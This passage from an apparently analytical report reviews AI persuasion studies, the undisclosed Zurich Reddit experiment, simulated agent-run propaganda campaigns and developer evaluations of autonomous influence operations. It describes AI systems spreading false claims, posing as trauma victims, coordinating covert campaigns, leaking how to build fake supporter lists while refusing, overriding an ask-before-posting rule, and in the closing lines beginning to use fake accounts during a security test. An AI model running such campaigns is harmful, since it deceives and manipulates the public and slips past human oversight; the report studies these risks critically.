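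In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. The 18 human canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased it by 6.6 pence. Other recent work finds effects on choices as well as opinions. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

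The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded.

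This is a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve every message. Reading a 294-word message takes about a minute, and checking its claims takes far longer. An agent that had to wait for approval would lose its speed and perhaps some of its persuasive power. However, the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. If the approver caused only a short delay and let long messages through, the agent might lose very little persuasive power.

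The researchers also disabled pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI text out of the human conversations but slowed the humans down. More importantly, no debater could edit the AI's messages, so the experiments show that AI alone beats experts alone but not whether an expert working with the AI would beat the AI.

### Help before the conversation starts

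People had helped the AI before these experiments began. Its instructions used a strategy that had worked best in a larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), later published in *Science*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points on average, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, about 27% more. Two approaches that people use with some success did worse than the simple instruction. These were appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which uses slow, sympathetic questioning.

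A person who knows which strategy works can therefore make an AI a good deal more persuasive with a single instruction that applies to every conversation.

Software can also pick the best draft, which a person did in the GPT-3 study. The 2025 experiments used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, enough to match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less.

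Giving the models personal information about participants, the kind of knowledge human campaigners are supposed to have, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average in the 2025 experiments, and never more than one point. Researchers disagree more about whether conversation helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' study, published in *Science*, is much larger, which is a reason to give it more weight, but its conversations lasted nine minutes on average and gave the model room for far more than 200 words.

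A human editor could still make a clear difference to accuracy. In the 2025 study, an average of 16% of the models' claims were inaccurate, rising to about 30% in the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model was told to use made-up information and became no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the partner had lied.

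If so, replacing an agent's false claims with true ones would barely change how persuasive it is. The audience would benefit, but an owner who cares only about persuasion would have no reason to pay for fact-checking.

### A week with a false friend

Most of these conversations lasted no more than 15 minutes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam over a week. Participants chatted every day with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent. The conversations stayed platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

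Participants trusted the agent more than the human (p = 0.007 on the combined score), and 46% did what the agent asked, compared with 18% for the human. They sent the agent 70 to 80% of all their messages, and one described spending time with it as "almost addictive".

Only 22 people finished the study, so the difference in compliance is about ten people against four. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the agent and a puzzle app for the human, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without the experience of real scammers or the threats that drive many of them. Gressel and colleagues took their measurements at the end of the week, so the study doesn't show how long the trust lasted. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

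The agent won participants' trust without anyone improving its messages, but the researchers still thought it needed human supervision to keep participants safe. Automatic alerts flagged signs of distress, a person read the chats twice a day, and there were rules for stopping.

### Voters, and what is left months later

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In a *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. There were 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Smithsonian Magazine reported that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about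 ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

The study included no human persuader, so it doesn't show what one would have added. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. A covert persona wouldn't have cooperative participants, but it also wouldn't put people on their guard.

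Some of the effect was still there a month later. The *Science* study also found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have the longest follow-up, with 2,782 participants rating the policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

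So the AI's lead over people shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. That lead would help a campaign owner who needs people to act within a week, such as a fraudster or a party on the eve of an election, much more than one who wants to change people's beliefs permanently. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

### On Reddit, without consent

One experiment took place outside the laboratory, on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts with invented identities to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments. The forum's members did not know they were in an experiment until the moderators made it public in April 2025.

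In some comments the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For others, a second model had guessed the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The draft paper reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers decided not to publish it after the outcry.

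The moderators and Reddit condemned the experiment because nobody had consented to it, the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the AI had manipulated people with invented traumas and guesses about their private lives. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful. This is approval, the strictest form of supervision. It didn't prevent the main wrong, the deception, because the reviewers had designed that themselves. A reviewer who checks only whether a comment is abusive or dangerous will pass a polite, well-argued one in which an AI falsely claims to be a rape victim.

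The experiment is a more realistic test of persuasion than a survey, since the readers had chosen to be on r/changemyview. But the forum attracts people who invite others to change their minds. Deltas are also awarded publicly, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Since a person reviewed every comment, the experiment can't show whether the AI would have done better or worse without review.

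### From a paid conversation to a campaign

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour to read and answer what their partner wrote, whereas a campaign has to find people who will do that for nothing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers experiments up to October 2025, describes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots persuade about as well per person as video advertisements made by people. The cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot makes chatbots hard to use on a large scale.

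Suppose a party's agent writes to 100,000 people, and 2% of them stay for a full conversation. If the agent moves those 2,000 people by 12.9 points, the average shift across the whole audience is only about a quarter of a point, though even that could matter in a close election. If the effect shrinks to 1.9 points some months later, the average falls to about 0.04.

People in a real campaign also hear from the other side. In most of the experiments, participants heard one case from one partner, a stranger, and rated their opinion minutes later, before a friend, a newspaper or a rival's agent could answer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as a doctor writing to her patients. In the flu campaign, a short note from a resident's own doctor could persuade the resident more than 37 facts from a city computer.

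It's also unclear how much less persuasive a campaign would be if it disclosed that its messages come from an AI. Noels and colleagues cite work in which a label made AI-written arguments less persuasive, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study that found no such reduction. Results from Britain and America also may not hold elsewhere. According to the same 2026 paper, earlier research has mostly tested arguments about public policy on Western participants.

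The researchers also did some of the campaign owner's work in advance by choosing the topic, recruiting the audience and telling the model what to argue. In a campaign, somebody or something has to decide whom to approach, how to get an answer, and what to do when the news changes. Nobody has yet compared agents with human campaigners on those decisions, where people may still add the most. In the party's campaign, a local organiser who persuaded 4% of the audience to talk instead of 2% would double the total effect with the same messages.

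## Simulated social networks in which agents run the campaign

Researchers can let agents make those decisions if they also simulate the audience. They build software that imitates a social media platform, with accounts, followers and feeds, and have an LLM play the users. Some accounts belong to a campaign and the rest represent the public. In each round, the program shows an agent a selection of posts, and the agent can write a post, reply, re-share or do nothing.

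Simulating a campaign avoids the ethical problem of testing covert propaganda on real voters. Researchers can also rerun the simulation with fewer accounts or a different strategy to see what changes. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* that nobody can do this with a real campaign. The program also records who saw which post.

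Before LLMs, researchers building social simulations had to write a rule by hand for every social tendency, such as how an agent decides to cooperate or whom it talks to, according to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). With an LLM, they only have to describe the person each agent plays. These agents can behave more like people, but nobody can read the rules they follow, which makes it harder to tell whether a result comes from a social process or from a quirk of the model.

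### Ten agents and a hashtag

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Southern California (USC), tests whether campaign agents would coordinate without a person directing them. The simulated network imitated X and had 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them had the goal of promoting a political candidate and spreading a hashtag that was new to the other agents. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

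The researchers compared three conditions, running each ten times for 50 rounds. In one, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In another, they were also told which accounts were their teammates. In the third and most organised, they met privately every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had done and proposed strategies. A separate coordinating agent then ranked the proposals by popularity and sent the top five to all the campaign agents.

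| | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to each other's posts | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| Overlap in what two campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of campaign agents' own posts (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
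| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Even the agents that knew only their goal gave 83% of their re-shares to one another, although they held a fifth of the accounts. The hashtag probably explains much of this, because an agent trying to spread a hashtag will tend to re-share posts that contain it, and at first only other campaign agents were writing such posts.

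Orlando and colleagues emphasize the middle column most. They conclude that just knowing who is on the team produces coordination almost as strong as meeting to plan. But the instructions in their appendix show that agents in this condition received both their teammates' names and an order to coordinate with them, which described coordination as mandatory. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of that order.

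A narrower set of behaviors arose without instructions. The agents that knew only their goal ended up boosting one another. Agents in the other conditions received no instructions on how to coordinate, but began to repeat messages that had already done well, re-share posts their teammates had already boosted, and agree on common phrases. Real influence operations use much the same tactics, though descriptions of them may well have been in the LLM's training data.

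The effect on the simulated public was more modest. As the campaign became better organised, ordinary agents re-shared its posts more often, but they didn't comment more often, and the campaign's audience didn't become more varied. Sympathetic agents started using the hashtag soon after they first saw it, while opponents needed many more exposures. The researchers didn't measure beliefs, and they note that using the hashtag doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with the campaign.

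The hashtag percentages and the average numbers of re-shares and comments per post may come from three runs per condition instead of ten. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) had earlier posted a preprint under the same title with only three runs. Most of the coordination figures changed slightly between the two versions, but these percentages and averages did not, and neither did the standard deviations of the percentages.

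A larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigning, showed the same general pattern. Three smaller models did worse and often failed to write campaign posts that fitted the conversation. The platform did not moderate posts or suspend accounts in any of the simulations, so Orlando and colleagues present their results as comparisons between conditions, not estimates of real-world impact.

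The university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), was bolder. In it, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says that the threat is "already technically possible". That is fair for coordination inside a simulated network, but people had chosen the candidate, hashtag, team and personas, and the simulator supplied accounts that nobody could remove. According to the preprint, a random number generator also governed which actions the agents took, while the LLM supplied the content. The agents gave reasons for re-sharing particular posts, so the model seems to have influenced which posts they picked, but perhaps had less influence on whether they acted at all.

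### How many accounts, and what they do

Buitrago López and colleagues, at the University of Murcia in Spain, did measure beliefs. Their network had 1,000 agents, and they varied the share of hostile accounts from 0 to 4, 6, 8, 15, 30 and 45%, with five runs at each level. They tried three strategies:

- **Release:** the hostile accounts spread a new story, in this case about immigration, through ordinary posts and replies.
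- **Support:** they find the dominant story in a discussion about China, Europe and the United States, and boost it with posts, replies, likes and shares.
- **Counter:** they find the dominant story in a discussion about the war in Ukraine, and reply to posts that express it with a competing story.

People chose the topic, audience, strategy and number of accounts in advance, and fixed rules determined when and how each agent acted. The LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only wrote the posts and, for Support and Counter, identified the dominant story and rated how closely each new post matched it. If the match was close enough, a rule triggered the response. Buitrago López and colleagues call this "AI-enabled or hybrid" rather than fully autonomous.

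Reach here means the share of ordinary agents who read at least one message from a hostile account. Release had low and erratic reach with few accounts, and passed 80% only when hostile accounts made up 30% of the network. Support typically reached over 80% at every share of hostile accounts tested. Counter needed the fewest accounts. With 40 (4% of the network), it reached more than 90% of ordinary agents in four runs out of five.

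Support reached nearly everyone but changed beliefs little, because agreement with the dominant story was already rising in the runs without hostile accounts. Release changed beliefs mainly when there were many hostile accounts. Counter had the largest effect. Agreement with the original story fell at every level tested, whereas it grew over time without Counter.

In this simulation, 40 accounts that joined active conversations reached more agents than 150 that only posted their own story. That would matter for supervision, because an agent can join a conversation in time only if no one delays it. But each strategy had its own topic, so Counter may have done best partly because simulated opinions on Ukraine were easier to move. The network also had no recommendation algorithm or moderators. The definition of reach is broad, since an agent that read one hostile reply counts the same as one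 that read hundreds. That definition would hide the kind of concentration that Eady and colleagues found in the Russian campaign of 2016.

The belief measure could also miss some changes in belief. The researchers had an LLM answer five questions about the target story in the role of each agent, once before the campaign and at four points during it. They turned the answers into five numbers between 0 and 1, normalised them, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If normalising means scaling the five numbers to add up to one, as the measure normally requires, then an agent whose answers all rose from 0.4 to 0.8 would show no change. The researchers' comparison of strategies seems to rely on plots of average agreement, which don't have this problem.

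### An AI in place of the campaign director

In *IO Factory* (August 2026), AI takes over more of the campaign, with an AI manager doing the work of a human director. The manager reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the campaign accounts, but never posts anything itself. The accounts then choose their own actions from a permitted list.

The campaign goes through ten phases. The campaign accounts first study the simulated population (reconnaissance) and draft stories with the manager (narrative design). They then establish themselves on the platform (infrastructure) and publish their first campaign posts (content production). Those posts are relayed through other accounts (laundering), brought into existing conversations (integration), and repeated widely (amplification). The campaign accounts then step back, though the simulated public, called "civilians",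 may still come across the material (absorption). Next, the manager can revise its guidance or return the campaign to an earlier phase (adaptation), and the run ends with an evaluation. Fixed conditions, such as a minimum number of posts, mostly determine when the campaign moves to the next phase.

The researchers ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each campaign. Both simulations in a pair had the same platform and the same 10,000 civilians, but only one had the manager and 1,000 campaign accounts. One campaign aimed to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another aimed to reduce trust in public institutions. All of these runs used the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B.

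Every civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for each belief. When the program processes a post that a civilian has seen, an LLM judge rates it, and a formula fixed in advance converts the rating into a change in the score:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

- p is how persuasive the judge finds the post.
- τ is how much the civilian trusts its source.
- u is how readily this civilian's beliefs change.
- r is a weight for repetition, which shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum.
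- λ is how quickly this particular belief changes.
- d is the direction in which the post pushes the belief.
- γ is how confident the judge is in its reading.

The new score is the old score plus Δ, limited to the range 0 to 10. Suppose a civilian's trust in public institutions is 6, and she sees a post accusing a ministry of corruption. Let p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.4, d = −1 and γ = 0.8. Then Δ = −0.096, and her score falls to 5.904. If she sees the same post again and r has dropped to 0.5, her score falls by another 0.048 to 5.856. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a post from a source she doesn't trust at all (τ = 0) would have no effect, however persuasive it was.

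Beliefs also drift without a campaign, so the researchers subtract the drift in the matched run. They call the result directional lift:

L = q × [(A_end − A_start) − (B_end − B_start)]

A is the civilians' average score in the run with the campaign, B is their average score in the run without it, and q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it. If average trust falls from 5.5 to 5.0 with the campaign and from 5.5 to 5.3 without it, the changes are −0.5 and −0.2, and the difference is −0.3. For a campaign meant to lower trust, q is −1, so the lift is 0.3.

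The actual lifts, on a scale from 0 to 10, were 0.132 for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions, all with p < 0.001. The first two campaigns moved the average civilian by about 1.3% of the scale. The campaign against public institutions moved the average civilian by 3.4% of the scale, over a run in which the program processed roughly 60 exposures per civilian.

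The size of these shifts depends on λ, which the designers chose, so comparing them with the shifts that AI conversations produced in real people would mean nothing. Doubling λ would have roughly doubled the simulated shifts, even with the same posts and the same civilians. The low p-values show that the simulator responded consistently when the researchers added a campaign, but they are no evidence that real people would respond in the same way.

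The difference in lifts doesn't show that distrust spreads more easily than a taste for eating insects, because the campaigns also differed in other ways. The campaign against public institutions had one target instead of two, and about 90% of its exposures changed a civilian's score, compared with about 30% in the other campaign. Average lifts can also hide differences between civilians. In the public-institutions runs, the researchers' measure of the spread in civilians' scores was 22% higher with the campaign than without it, so the campaign probably moved some civilians much further than others.

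### "Fully autonomous"

One of the researchers announced this work in the TechLetters newsletter (*We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*) as a demonstration that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". The paper, however, describes the results as simulator measurements that "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness".

The two statements are compatible, since an agent can run a whole campaign without convincing anybody. According to the newsletter, people specified the beliefs to change, the direction and the operating limits before each run, then left the individual actions to the software. Human involvement was limited to goal-setting, so it is reasonable to call the agents "autonomous" within the simulator.

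The phrase "the whole information campaign" is harder to defend. A real campaign owner has to keep fake accounts running while a platform tries to remove them, but nothing in the simulation tried to remove the accounts. The manager's summaries also included how far the civilians' beliefs had moved, which no real propagandist gets to see. An AI manager that adapts well with this information might adapt badly without it.

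### Audiences and judges made from the same model

In *IO Factory*, the same model devised the stories, wrote the posts, chose the actions of both campaign accounts and civilians, managed the campaign and judged how persuasive each post was. It drafted the stories from a description of the belief it was supposed to change, then rated the posts against that same description. The posts would therefore probably score well whether or not they convinced other readers.

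LLM judges seem to favour text from their own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this preference across 13,760 judgements in which eight models ranked answers to medical questions and simulated consultations. Subtracting the matched run removes some of this bias from the lifts, because the same model also writes the civilians' posts. But only the campaign accounts wrote towards the judge's own criteria, and the subtraction can't remove that advantage.

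A judge from a different company would help less than one might expect, because LLMs resemble one another more than they resemble people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 3,016 pairs of replies from Reddit's r/changemyview. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The LLMs played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. They were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed considerably more with one another.

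Some of that error is unavoidable, since an argument that persuades one person may not persuade a similar person. But the LLMs also differed from people in systematic ways. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the LLMs preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The LLMs also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A campaign that adapts to simulated civilians could therefore end up with posts that persuade LLMs but not people. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model related to the one in the Murcia study, was especially easy to convince. If the larger model shares that tendency, the hostile accounts in that study had an audience that was unusually easy to persuade.

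*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares LLMs with people more directly. In the study, 391 people in Britain rated their views on three topics, read three Reddit comments about each, and rated their views again. For each person, an LLM given the same background, personality and starting opinion read the same comments. The LLMs changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They gave neutral answers too often and couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the USC simulation, made the largest errors of the six main models and was the only one with a clear bias in one direction.

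Five of the six got the average final opinion about right when they started from a real person's opinion, but failed altogether without it. This is a serious problem for long simulations, which use real opinions only at the start, if at all. After each round, the agents hold views that an LLM produced, and the next round builds on those views. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". It may have happened in the Murcia runs without hostile accounts, where agreement rose with two of the three stories and fell with the other, although nobody was campaigning. Real discussions can also shift opinion, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from the model.

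Simulated crowds also tend to be too uniform. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports that most papers that checked for this found less variety among LLM agents than among people. This could be the most damaging flaw in simulations of influence campaigns, because a fraud or an extremist movement can succeed by finding a few unusually receptive people, and a simulated crowd of moderate, similar agents may not contain any.

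Results can even depend on how an agent's personality description is formatted. Ye and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the USC study, had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same strategic personality either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. Switching between the two formats changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but only by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

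They argue that a simulation needs modest checks if it is meant only to suggest hypotheses, stronger ones if it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest if it is meant to guide policy. By that standard, the USC finding about teammates needs the stronger checks because it is an explanation, but it rests on one main model, one hashtag and one wording of the instructions. *IO Factory* reports preliminary runs with other models, which completed their campaigns but produced different narratives.

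### A comparison nobody made

None of the three studies varied human supervision. Orlando and colleagues varied what the agents knew about each other and whether they met to plan, while Buitrago López and colleagues varied the strategy and the number of accounts. *IO Factory* compared a full campaign with no campaign. Its campaign accounts and AI manager were always present or absent together, so the results can't show what the manager contributed or whether a human director would have done better. The USC results are weak evidence that central planning adds little, because regular strategy meetings improved only some measures, and not by much.

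Researchers could fairly easily use simulators to test at least one drawback of supervision. They could rerun the Counter strategy with every reply delayed by an hour or a day, as if a person had to approve it, and measure how much reach the campaign lost. They could also have a person replace the agent as manager in half of the runs, and give both only the information that a real campaign would have.

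The benefit of a supervisor's local knowledge would be much harder to simulate. If the model gets a town's slang wrong, a simulated resident played by the same model may not notice, so a human editor's correction would appear to make no difference.

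## Tests of agents acting with little supervision

Developers also use simulated networks to test how well a model can run a campaign without human help. They give the model a goal, tools and a simulated public, then score what it accomplishes.

### Running a campaign alone

Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a multi-step influence operation without human prompting (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026).

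*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises the method from the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks. The method used two campaigns. One aimed to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate by faking a grassroots movement, and the other aimed to find and inflame demographic divisions. The simulated platforms moderated posts, simulated users pushed back, and each campaign had 70 success criteria. To separate ability from willingness, Anthropic tested "helpful-only" models, which get less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

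Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria in the turnout campaign and 42.1% in the other. The older Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic reported that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and concluded that both would still need substantial human direction. For Mythos Preview, "more than half" seems to mean an average of 51% across the two campaigns. It was weak at managing personas and networks, coordinating content delivery, and manipulating people at scale, which are most of the abilities a swarm needs beyond writing.

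By September the scores were much higher, but the test had been revised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes campaigns lasting several simulated weeks. The model could acquire accounts, post, and track its results, while the environment banned accounts and limited how fast they could post. Each model made eight attempts at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. The table shows median scores at the hardest level.

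| Helpful-only model | Turnout campaign (out of 32) | Division campaign (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The account bans make this test harder in one respect than *IO Factory*, which had none. But here too, one company's models both wrote the posts and played the audience.

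Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold covers models that can run deceptive influence operations from end to end with "less than 10% human oversight". A Tier 2 model must also be able to build relationships by itself, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. In a test with simulated users, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was at or near the highest score the test could measure, and because simulated users can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

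The second reason is sound, but it applied before the test began. If simulated users can't establish that a model has reached Tier 2, no score on this test could have done so. A low score could still reassure Anthropic, but a high one would show only that it needs a better test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's threshold for biological risks, asking what higher number would have triggered it. That review covers the November system card for Mythos 5.2, which has its own section on influence campaigns, so the September scores are no longer the latest.

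It's also unclear whether the 10% refers to decisions, messages or hours of work, which can give very different answers. If the manager of the flu campaign chose only the audience and the main argument, she would have made two decisions out of thousands, but probably the two that mattered most.

The test provides little evidence of how much help an agent needs, because the agent works alone, which is only the first step of the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed. Adding a condition in which an experienced campaigner could answer the agent's questions, or correct its plan once a week, would show whether human help could recover the missing points. Mythos 5.1 already scores so close to the maximum that the test would also need to leave more room for improvement for any benefit from the campaigner's help to be visible.

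### Refusing a whole campaign, or part of one

With their normal training, Anthropic's models refused to run these campaigns. Mythos Preview completed almost none of either campaign, and the September models declined both. The scores therefore measure what a campaign owner could get from a model this capable if it didn't refuse, not whether a model would start such a campaign by choice.

Both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules, which makes them easy to recognise. Violations are harder to recognise when a model sees only part of a campaign or when the campaign's purpose emerges slowly. In the September tests, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.7% of 300 single requests that broke the election rules, but it handled only 90% of longer election conversations appropriately. In one of those conversations, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities.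 The model kept refusing to write the list, but its refusals described how to compile one.

When it had control of a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused about 86% of 112 harmful tasks, which covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products. The tasks differ too much from running a whole campaign for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that a model refuses parts of a campaign less reliably than it refuses the whole. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Many campaign owners never encounter these refusals because they use models that have had their safeguards removed.

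### Autonomy and memory on a live network

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), at Columbia University, put agents on Moltbook and varied how much freedom their instructions gave them. Moltbook is a real, Reddit-like network for AI agents, and people can watch it. The researchers ran 13 agents for a week using OpenClaw, a program that lets an LLM act continuously and keep notes. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions in total.

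Four of the agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, were used to test autonomy and memory in a two-by-two design. The two high-autonomy agents were told to post freely, use their own judgement and not wait for human input. The two low-autonomy agents were told to ask themselves whether a post was necessary, accurate and safe, and to stay silent if in doubt. One agent of each kind kept its memory between sessions, and the other started afresh every time.

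| Agent | Autonomy | Memory | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Full | 89 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Drifter | High | None | 66 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Full | 85 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | None | 93 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Control | Default | Default | 92 | 7.8 | 8 |

Maverick asked far more questions than the others, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to its combination of high autonomy and memory. Ghost had no memory and was instructed to be cautious about joining new communities, but it was active in more communities than any of the other 12 agents. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form habits. Or Ghost may have been unable to follow the instruction, since an agent that remembers nothing can't tell which communities are new to it. If so, removing an agent's memory to make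 it safer could also disable some of the checks it is supposed to run on itself.

However, these explanations concern differences between single agents. The 400 sessions are repeated observations of one Maverick and one Ghost. An interesting thread on the first day could have sent an agent in a direction it followed all week, and a second agent with identical instructions might have done something else. Memory was associated with more communities among the high-autonomy agents and fewer among the low-autonomy ones, which could be a real interaction or chance. Telling which would require many agents in each cell.

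"Low autonomy" also meant something quite different here from human supervision. Sentinel and Ghost checked themselves, and no person approved their posts. All four agents had the same powers and differed only in what their instructions said about using them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, a paper that sets out a research programme, suggest varying autonomy through the range of actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. Either would be closer to what people usually mean by supervision. (A second agent as checker would be a different arrangement again.)

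The instructions also conflicted. OpenClaw's standard rules require an agent to ask its user before posting in public. But in this experiment, another file required every agent to comment on other agents' posts in every session, and they did. A written rule to ask first is a weak safeguard if another instruction can override it. Software that blocks a post until somebody approves it doesn't depend on how the agent reconciles its instructions.

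*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes testing whether an idle agent still does anything when every prompt, timer and outside event is removed. By that test, the agents on Moltbook didn't decide to be active, because a timer started them and they followed a checklist. They did choose which posts to answer and what to write. Separating the decision to act from the choice of action is useful. But Presgraves' ratings of six systems are weak evidence, because he did all the scoring and the only system that passed was the one he develops.

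Owners also had a large influence on their agents' wording. In another part of the experiment, Wilson and colleagues gave agents different personality descriptions and kept everything else the same. Average length ranged from 9 words for a terse "Oracle" to 261 for an "Explainer". An agent described as a contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the control. The autonomy and memory settings had much smaller effects. These measurements don't cover persuasion, and the audience was other agents, so the study can't show whether more autonomy would make an influence agent more effective.

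### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026 an agent used covert influence without having an influence goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks were off.

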